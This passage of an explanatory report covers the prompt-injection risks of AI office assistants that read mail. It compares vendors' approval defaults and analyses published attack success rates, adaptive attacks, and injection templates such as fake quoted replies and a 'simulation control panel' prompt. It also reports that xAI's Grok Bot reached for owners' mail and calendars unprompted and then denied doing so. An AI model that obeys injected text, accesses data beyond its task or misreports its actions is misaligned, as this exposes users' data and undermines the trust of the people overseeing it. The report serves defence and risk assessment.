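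| Gemini in Gmail and Workspace | Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive | Reads these to answer questions | | Each source of data |

All of these assistants can read mail from strangers and private files without asking each time. Gemini and Copilot are part of the office software, so the user doesn't have to connect an account. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) presents this as a convenience, since users no longer have to supply background with every question. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* explains that Cowork can open only what the employee can already open. That keeps it out of a colleague's mailbox, but EchoLeak and ReLeak targeted only data the employee could open. If ChatGPT's memory is on, OpenAI may also use information from a connected Google account to personalise later chats.

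The vendors differ most on sending messages. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's default setting is "Allow low-risk actions" unless another policy overrides it. OpenAI says that sending an email or an invitation may need more review, but it doesn't promise that ChatGPT will ask before every message. ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks, can check a user's mail and write replies. Zapier reports that the desktop version of ChatGPT Work stops to ask the user by default. Users can also choose two looser levels, auto-review and full access, according to TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*

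Copilot Chat shows the employee a draft in a mail form, where she can change the text and recipients before sending it herself, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot Cowork sends mail itself, but only after showing a preview and getting approval. Microsoft's *Application card* calls this approval system Cowork's "primary safety mechanism" and lists Anthropic's Claude models as the ones Cowork uses. Anthropic has moved most of its own customers away from such prompts, so two companies using the same family of models have made opposite choices about who checks an email before it goes out.

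The Gemini row covers only reading, the subject of Google's notices on these settings. Google also allows other agents. According to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*, employees can use these agents by default, and an administrator can turn access off and then allow particular ones.

Microsoft's defaults are stricter for browsing than for mail. Cowork's browser can use sites where the employee is already signed in, and futurework.blog's *Copilot Cowork browser use* (2026) reports that it stays off until an administrator enables it. But Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* told administrators that the preview of Cowork itself, including its ability to send mail with approval, was on by default for eligible organisations.

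Smaller customers often get looser default settings. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that apps start switched on in ChatGPT Business, while new apps generally start switched off in Enterprise and Edu. Claude's Team plan starts in automatic mode and its Enterprise plan in manual mode. Vendors can reasonably assume that a large company has someone who will review a feature and turn it on. A small company may have nobody to do this, so it gets the settings that most need reviewing.

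### Anthropic's change in October 2026

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. In auto mode, a model checks Claude's actions instead of the user approving each one. The change covers the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise customers stay in manual mode, except in Claude's side panel in the Chrome browser, and Anthropic has promised to email their administrators before that changes.

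What happens to a particular action depends on the mode and on a separate setting for each tool that connects Claude to another service. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* sets out the combinations:

| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the automated check, unless the tool is marked as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the check flags it | Runs |
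| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Never runs | Never runs | Never runs |

Suppose the sales manager has connected Claude to her mailbox and left the sending tool on "Needs approval". In manual mode, she sees each reply before it goes out, but in auto mode it goes out unless the check blocks it. She can restore the approval prompt by choosing "Always ask" for that tool, an option that Anthropic was still rolling out.

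"Always allow" also has a different effect in auto mode, where it skips the automated check rather than the user's own review. A person who clicked it months ago to avoid prompts may not realise this. Anthropic closed a similar gap in Claude Code, where auto mode ignores the broadest of these standing permissions so that commands can't avoid the check. Anthropic's default for organisations is more cautious. Members can't use "Always allow" in Cowork for tools that change things unless an owner enables it, and they have to approve such tools for each task. It is unclear how that approval works in auto mode, so an owner who wants a person to approve every message would have to turn auto mode off.

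Anthropic's main argument is that human reviewers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the model's check did. It also reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The model's check gives these people a check they didn't have. But for someone who reads every draft before approving it, it replaces a review that may have been better, particularly if she knows which customer gets which discount.

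On its Cowork help page, Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or switch back to manual approval, for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name. Answering customers and paying invoices are the main work of an office assistant, so the default doesn't match this advice.

### Options, labels and administrators

Vendors also offer stricter protections that customers can choose to turn on. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode closes most routes for data to leave, though OpenAI says it is not intended for everyone. Claude's "Always ask" setting is another option. To benefit from such settings, the sales manager would have to know about prompt injection, find the setting and decide that the protection was worth the lost features, all before the hostile email arrived.

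"Elevated Risk" labels give her some of that information. In February 2026 OpenAI began putting the same label on certain features across ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. For example, the label on the setting that lets Codex use the internet comes with an explanation of what changes, what the risks are and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI says the industry hasn't yet fully addressed the risks of some of these features, and that users should be able to decide whether to accept those risks. It will remove a label when it judges that better security has made the feature safe enough for general use.

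A risk label doesn't change how a feature works. A user reads it once, when she turns the feature on, but the dangerous message comes later and looks like any other. In ChatGPT's app permissions, OpenAI says that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk and omits it from the standard account-wide menu, though a user may still find it for a single app. Omitting it probably protects more people than the warning does.

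Administrators have much finer controls than users. In ChatGPT, they can choose which apps employees may use and, for many apps, which actions. An administrator could let ChatGPT read Outlook and draft emails but not send them. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes a control center where administrators can see and manage such settings in one place. Microsoft says Copilot's web search is on unless an administrator turns it off with a policy.

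Permissions also need review when a product gains new abilities. When Claude's Gmail connection gained the ability to send mail in August 2026, a company that had approved it for reading mail now had a tool that could also send it. In ChatGPT, an administrator can choose to accept all new actions in an app, only those that read, or none. This setting doesn't turn off actions that were already on.

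Content controls mostly limit the private data an assistant can read. In some Enterprise workspaces, an administrator can stop ChatGPT from reading Outlook messages that carry a chosen sensitivity label, or block whole shared drives. This keeps the assistant away from the company's most confidential material, although the Outlook control doesn't check labels inside attachments. These controls do little about mail from strangers, which doesn't normally carry the company's labels.

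Some controls also cover less than an administrator might expect. Cowork follows an organisation's limits on network access, but Anthropic notes that these limits don't apply to Claude's web search, its tool for fetching web pages or its connections to other services, including the Chrome extension. An owner who wants to close those routes too has to turn them off separately.

The person who decides may also be a colleague, as with ChatGPT's workspace agents, which one employee builds and others use. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions which change something need a person's approval by default, but that the agent's builder can alter this. Its users then depend on a choice they didn't make and may not know about.

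### What OpenAI asks of its customers

In its August 2026 guide for companies, OpenAI expects a vendor that operates an agent to secure the service, look after the underlying computers and keep customers separate from one another. The customer decides who may use the agent, which data and applications it can reach, what it may do and when a person must approve its actions. Whether or not a vendor operates the agent, OpenAI holds the person or organisation that deployed it responsible for the outcome.

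OpenAI asks security chiefs to start by listing every agent, its owner, and what it can reach and do. They should then estimate each agent's "effective blast radius", the harm it could still cause with all the controls working. Before they give an agent more access, they should write down how it could fail or be misused. They should also test it with malicious instructions in retrieved documents, review it whenever it gains a new tool, and make sure that staff can both stop it and revoke its access, because stopping a task may leave a valid login in another service.

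An example in the guide shows why a spending limit isn't enough. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be allowed, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

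OpenAI also recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. It warns that approving the final message doesn't undo the reading of sensitive records or stop data from leaving by another route, so companies using agents should also limit what they can read. OpenAI treats checks by another model as advisory and says they should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. If a company puts wrongly sent customer emails in that category, auto mode alone would not meet the guide's standard.

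This is sound advice, but following it is a job for a security department, which would keep an inventory, run tests with hostile documents and review each new tool. A firm of 20 people that turns on ChatGPT Business has the same responsibility and probably nobody to carry it out.

Following Anthropic's advice to Cowork users takes less work but means giving up more. The company tells them to avoid granting access to sensitive files, limit browsing to trusted sources, and watch for suspicious actions. Users who did this would be applying something like the Rule of Two by hand, in a product that combines all three capabilities by default.

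### Grok Bot

These arrangements mostly assume that a person has asked for something. In November 2026 a security company reported that xAI's Grok Bot, a workplace assistant, had been trying to read its owners' mail and calendars without being asked.

According to NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), two of the bots on its employees' accounts made 31 unprompted requests in five days to Google Calendar, Gmail, Slack, GitHub and Notion. Both first tried to open a calendar about four hours after setup, one of them while its owner's laptop was closed. NewCore noticed because the bots reached these services through its own gateway, which lets each request through only if the owner approves it on a phone within three minutes.

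The researchers then set up the second bot to confirm the finding. Its owner gave it real work once, approved each read for that call only, and declined its offers of regular check-ins four times in one afternoon. The bot replied that it would stop offering. The next morning, it tried to reach every application it had ever been connected to. When asked, it denied making any calls, and its chat history showed none. A different part of the system had started the requests, so the bot may have denied them only because it had no record of them.

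NewCore sells the gateway that caught the requests, and it recommends controls of that kind at the end of its report. The 31 requests are a poor guide to how often a normal bot reads mail, because all of them failed and a bot may retry after a failure. NewCore found no software vulnerability and reported no theft. It concludes that the reads would succeed without such a gateway, which is likely, but it did not observe this.

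According to NewCore, xAI's support team also confirmed that the requests were built-in background check-ins that neither users nor administrators could turn off. On 12 November, after NewCore had reported its findings, xAI added a setting to turn off the check-ins but left them on by default. xAI's documentation mentioned a bot that checks in by itself, but its list of product changes didn't say that the bot would read data.

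An assistant that starts tasks on its own is harder to secure, even if it never misbehaves. EchoLeak worked only after the employee asked a question that made Copilot retrieve the hostile email. A bot that checks the mailbox on its own can find such an email without anyone asking a question. Defences that compare an action with the user's request also don't work here, because there is no request. CaMeL and CapLite build their plans from that request, and Claude's automated check uses it to judge what the user wanted. Approval helps only if someone is available to give it.

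Other assistants also work without the user, but she normally sets up the task first, so there is at least an instruction on record. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that a ChatGPT task triggered by an event pauses when an action needs approval. Microsoft's preview guide for Cowork said that users could run a new scheduled task immediately to watch it and approve its actions. When a scheduled Claude task needs approval to use a tool, it may wait for an answer or finish without the tool, and the user can approve a tool for all future runs. Microsoft has also announced Scout, which Empowering.Cloud's *Microsoft 365 Compliance Digest* (2026) describes as an "always-on" agent that can act for its user in Outlook and Teams. How much Scout does without an instruction will matter more than the wording of its approval prompts.

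### Why the defaults are permissive

An assistant that asks for approval less often gets more done, and its vendor often earns more from it. Microsoft charges companies by how much their employees use Cowork, counting model responses, tool calls and browser tasks, though administrators can set spending limits. A task adds nothing to the bill while it waits for approval. Anthropic reports that programmers on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more code changes for review. Salespeople can use that figure to promote the mode, even though the programmers who adopted it may have been more productive already.

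Competition pushes vendors in the same direction, as the reviewer's complaint about Claude's earlier inability to send mail suggests. Reviewers are unlikely to praise an email assistant for lacking that ability.

Vendors also have a security argument for milder defaults, which are safer if people would otherwise work with no protection. OpenAI warns that strict controls drive people to tools their employer doesn't govern. Anthropic says that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Anthropic also stopped charging most Claude Code customers for the extra computing that auto mode's check uses, which removed one reason to choose the mode with no checks.

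But the vendor that chooses the default doesn't bear most of the loss when it fails. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, written for personal accounts, warns that malicious hidden instructions may deceive Copilot and tells users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." A court might divide the responsibility differently, and vendors do have to repair flaws and suffer damage to their reputations. Still, if Email-Bot sends one client's discount to another, the furniture maker loses the client.

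OpenAI answers calls for stricter defaults by saying that most users don't need Lockdown Mode. There is a good case for this, since known thefts by prompt injection are rare, most people are not valuable enough targets to justify a custom attack, and turning off live browsing for everyone would inconvenience millions of users every day.

The reply is weaker for email than for most uses of ChatGPT. A hostile message costs almost nothing to send, and Barracuda has analysed a phishing campaign in which somebody added text for AI assistants to ordinary criminal mail. Exposure also depends more on a person's job than on their rank. An executive's assistant may read mostly internal mail, while the sales manager's address is on the company website and her job is to answer strangers.

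## Are some kinds of assistant impossible to make safe today?

Suppose the sales manager wants an assistant that answers her mail overnight. It may look up whatever it needs, send whatever it judges right and change her calendar and customer records, and nobody watches it. Several security specialists think that nobody can build this safely yet. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the content they read.
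2. Attackers can keep trying, and can change their messages until one works.
3. The assistant's main tasks need untrusted content, private data and outbound action together.
4. Ordinary code can limit the harm only by forbidding some of those tasks.

If all four are true, an unattended assistant is unsafe when it reads an open inbox (one that anybody can write to) and is allowed to send or change anything. The third premise is the least disputed, and it applies to small requests as well as office work. An *Economist* article reprinted by Mint describes a feature that Apple advertised in 2024 and then delayed, which would have let people say "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended". To do that, the assistant has to read a private message that somebody else wrote, then go online and fetch the podcast.

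### The case against

Willison's version relies on the second premise. In June 2025 he complained about vendors whose filters catch "95% of attacks", because 95% is a failing grade in web security. In September he said the same of 99%, arguing that an attacker will look for the one attack in a hundred that gets through. He concludes that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three capabilities.

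Meta goes less far. Its ban on unsupervised operation is provisional and allows a reliable automatic check to replace human supervision, so it rules out current products but not necessarily future ones.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary one, but he thinks the risk in a language model can only be reduced, because the model only predicts the next token. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

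Bowley's *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* applies the argument to products that would replace a worker. His examples include a finance assistant that reads invoices, checks suppliers' websites and makes payments, and a support agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. He calls both unsafe right now. In his safer versions, the finance assistant drafts payments for a person to approve and the support agent only suggests refunds.

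There is disagreement about how strong the first premise has to be. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the research, finds that defences have reduced the risk without solving the problem in general. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible "in the general case". A reader objected that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks and did not prove it, and that a model that didn't process all its input as one stream of tokens might behave differently. The reader may well be right, but the argument about today's assistants requires only the weaker claim that no current model is guaranteed to resist prompt injection.

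*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on how the model works. Suppose a buyer's email says that Ana in finance has already agreed to send him the October price list. The assistant can't check this, so it has the same information whether Ana agreed or the buyer made it up. If it sends the list with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability *p* when the claim is false and 1 − *p* when the claim is true, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An assistant that sends the list 10% of the time falls for 10% of the frauds and turns away 90% of the honest buyers.

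Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian limit this result to situations where the assistant can't tell the two cases apart, and they don't claim that every product has such situations. If the software can look up Ana's approval in the company's records, the problem doesn't arise for that request. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as assistants work more independently. The arithmetic would be the same for a human clerk who had only the email, so it isn't evidence that an assistant is worse than a clerk.

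### Three replies

OpenAI answers by comparing the assistant to a customer-service employee whose employer caps refunds in software. The employer knows that some customers' lies or threats will succeed, but still offers refunds. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the same job would have, and to build those. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such deception better than a person, but says this isn't always feasible or worth the cost.

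This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one successful injection makes a product unsafe. But the employee in the comparison has limited powers, so OpenAI is accepting the fourth premise. The comparison doesn't defend an assistant that may send or change anything.

A second reply is to borrow safety margins from engineering. The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'* points to Victorian builders, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so built bridges much stronger than their calculations required. It recommends that AI engineers also work with margins and error rates, for example by using a more capable model than a task needs or by limiting how many requests a system takes from outside sources. Willison agreed with most of this but thought the approach wrong for security. Traffic on a bridge varies more or less by chance, but an attacker looks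 for the weakest point, so a margin that is ample for accidents may not help against an attack. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because The Economist also advises against giving such a system "the keys to the kingdom".

Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar gave the most optimistic reply in his remark about "defeating the lethal trifecta". Trajectory Labs' result of zero in 720 gives him some support. So does a separate test of browser agents, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Willison responded that he had predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agents in 2026, meaning a catastrophe that people had been warned about, and that he would dearly like to be wrong.

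Other tests of the same generation of models found that some attacks succeeded. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 in August, attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other content succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time on average, depending on the version. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that such figures count successes in a company's test environments and aren't the probability of a real breach.

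### What a small failure rate means

If each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, half the rate Gray Swan measured for Opus 5, then an attacker who makes a thousand independent tries on one target has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who sends one message to a million assistants can expect to compromise about 1,000 of them. A failure rate that would be good for a person doing careful work is therefore little comfort when attempts cost the attacker almost nothing.

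Both results assume that every try is independent and equally likely to work. Published tests with repeated tries allow a rough check. The table's figures for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic, as quoted by Schneier. Those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6, which was tested operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-try rate.

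| Model | One try | Repeated tries, measured | If the tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |

Repeated tries raised the attacker's success rate in every test, but by less than the formula predicts, and for Opus 4.5 the gap was much larger at 100 tries than at 10. This is probably because an average rate mixes easy situations with hard ones, and once the attack has worked in the easy ones, further tries go mostly to the hard ones. The 63% for a thousand tries on one target is therefore probably too high, provided the attacker learns nothing from earlier tries. Small models may have less of this protection.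 *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated attempts on a model with 1.5 billion parameters were close to independent. An attacker who knew the best type of prompt would succeed within ten attempts 99.6% of the time, or 93.6% if they kept resending the same prompt.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed far more often than independent tries would predict. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for things like summaries. Emails from a fixed set got it to send an unrequested message in 0.67% of cases. At that rate, 45 independent tries would succeed at least once in about 26% of scenarios. When another model rewrote the emails using feedback on each failure, with up to 45 tries per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7% of them. The rewritten emails usually quoted a fake earlier reply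 in which the user said her assistant handled such things.

The attacking model's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so better writing contributed more to its success than repeated attempts. The test favoured the attacker, which could see the assistant's instructions. Those instructions also told the assistant to act without checking with the user, and any unrequested email the assistant sent counted as a success, even if it leaked nothing. The result agrees with Nasr and colleagues' findings on adaptive attacks, but it is weak evidence about how often real data would leak.

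A thousand hostile emails to one sales manager would also be conspicuous. David C recommends logging an assistant's failed attempts to use its tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get a message right. This works if the attacker practises on the victim, but not if he practises on his own account with the same product, where only the vendor could notice.

### One flaw in a million assistants

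A rate of 0.1% could arise in two quite different ways. Perhaps every hostile text works once in a thousand times, by luck. Or perhaps one text in a thousand exploits a flaw and works every time, on every copy of the assistant. A test that tries many texts once each can't distinguish the two, but the consequences differ greatly:

| What the attacker does | Luck | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one text 1,000 times to one target | 63% chance of success | 0.1% chance |
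| Sends 1,000 different texts to one target | 63% chance | 63% chance |
| Sends one untested text to a million assistants | About 1,000 fall | Usually none, but a 0.1% chance that all fall |
| Sends a million assistants a text that worked on his own account | About 1,000 fall | All fall |

The expected number of victims in the third row is 1,000 whether or not the flaw is shared. In the last row, the number depends on whether the flaw is shared, because an attacker can search in private for text that exploits a shared flaw and then send only the text that works.

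Real models lie somewhere in between. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Against the most resistant, Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. But when the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had beaten, at least half worked again. If success had been pure luck, hardly any would have. A text that has worked once is therefore far more dangerous than you would expect from the average rate.

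One of these texts, a template that told the model the conversation was a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded with only small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the sampled attacks that beat Qwen3, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, so an attacker gains little by practising on a weak free model. Competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers seldom do, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

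The comparison with an employee is weakest here, because an attacker can rehearse on an exact copy of the assistant. If the text works on the copy, it may work the same night at thousands of companies. A swindler who fools one clerk learns something about clerks but has to start again with the next one, who has different habits and may have heard a warning.

When all users of an assistant share a flaw, the vendor can repair it for everybody at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, while employers have to train clerks one at a time. How much this helps defenders depends on who finds the flaw first and how long the repair takes. Microsoft needed at least twelve weeks to close one of the ReLeak routes. Users' inboxes also differ, so a text that worked on the attacker's own account will fail on some others.

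### Three meanings of "safe"

People who disagree about these assistants often mean different things by "safe". In the strictest sense, an assistant is safe only if no injection succeeds. The first two premises are enough to rule this out today for any assistant that reads strangers' mail, even one that only writes summaries, since a hostile email can falsify the summary. Nobody in the dispute seriously promises this kind of safety, and hardly any office system meets a comparable standard for fraud.

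A second meaning of "safe" is that harm stays within a stated limit, whatever the model does. Safety in this sense depends on the fourth premise, and mathematics can help. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses software that checks every step of a proof to study agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. Dongol compares each agent with a hypothetical version that has the same plan and restrictions but a model that never obeys an injection. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the hypothetical version.

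Under one theorem, any such agent is secure if the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call. The withdrawal has to happen at that first read because an agent that reads a hostile email and then a secret can leak the secret if it is still able to send. However, an agent that has lost its sending tool can't reply to what it has just read. Dongol points out that software that refuses every action would also count as secure, so a developer has to measure separately whether the agent still does its job.

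The proof has gaps that matter for Email-Bot. It covers leaks but not sabotage, such as emptying the mailbox, and it excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. It does allow useful disclosure. If the sales manager lets the assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an attacker gains nothing from an injection that triggers the same message, because he could have asked for a meeting himself.

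David C describes a similar rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. An assistant processing a customer's information could then look up only that customer's orders. If the information came from a complete stranger, the assistant could do very little.

A limit on each action isn't enough without a limit on the total. Suppose customer support may refund up to €50 without approval. A clerk who is deceived once loses the company €50, and she will get suspicious if the same story arrives all day. But if a text that always fools the assistant circulates on a forum and 1,000 customers use it, the company loses €50,000, even though each refund is within the limit. A daily maximum for all refunds together would limit the loss, but it would delay honest customers once it was reached.

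In the third meaning, an assistant is safe if its expected loss is lower than a human assistant's. For one kind of fraud, the expected yearly loss is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average cost of a success. Suppose a clerk receives 20 fraudulent emails a year and falls for one in a hundred, and each success costs €10,000. The expected loss is €2,000 a year. With an AI assistant that falls for 0.2% of the emails, it would be €400. But if an attacker finds a text that works on the assistant half the time and all 20 emails use it, the expected loss is €100,000.

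These numbers are invented, and the real ones seem to be unknown. Attack rates from tests don't show how many attempts reach ordinary inboxes, and nobody appears to have tested office clerks on the same emails. The four premises don't settle the question either, since a system can fail occasionally and still cost less than a person. An average also doesn't show whether losses are spread out or happen together. Clerks' mistakes are spread over companies and years, while one shared flaw could cause many companies to lose money in the same week, which would matter to an insurer even if the average loss were low.

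### Which assistants the argument rules out

The table sorts some common designs by these three meanings. "Plausible" means that no published measurement stands against it, and none proves it either.

| Assistant | No injection succeeds | Harm stays within a stated limit | Expected loss below a human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an open inbox and may send or change anything, unattended | No | No | Unknown |
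| The same, but a person approves each message and change | No | Only if the person notices | Unknown |
| Reads an open inbox unattended, while code fixes recipients, accessible records and total amounts | No | Yes, if the code covers every exit | Plausible |
| Reads an open inbox and shows summaries and drafts, with every exit closed | No | Yes for theft and changes, but a summary can mislead the user | Plausible |
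| Browses the web without private data or logins | No | Yes, apart from what the user typed in | Plausible |
| Reads only sources that deserve trust | Yes, while they do | Yes, while they do | Plausible |

The argument holds completely only in the first row, and for the second meaning it holds almost by definition. If the assistant may do anything with the account, the only limit on the harm is what the account can do. The conclusion matters because people want assistants with this much freedom, and some current settings come close to allowing it.

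Human approval moves a product into the table's second row, which Meta's rule permits. But approval doesn't set a limit in the table's sense, because people approved about one in four harmful requests even with the best display that Hossain and colleagues tried.

Assistants in the third row are the most useful ones that the argument doesn't rule out, and how much they can do depends on how much of a task code can check. They are well suited to delivery questions and meeting invitations. They can also pay an invoice if the supplier, the bank account and the maximum amount are already in the company's records, with any change of bank account going to a person. They aren't suited to writing free-form answers to complaints, because no code can judge whether a sentence gives away too much.

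The sales manager can therefore have part of the overnight assistant she wants. It could handle deliveries and appointments while she sleeps, but for complaints, price negotiations and most new customers it would draft replies for her to review in the morning.
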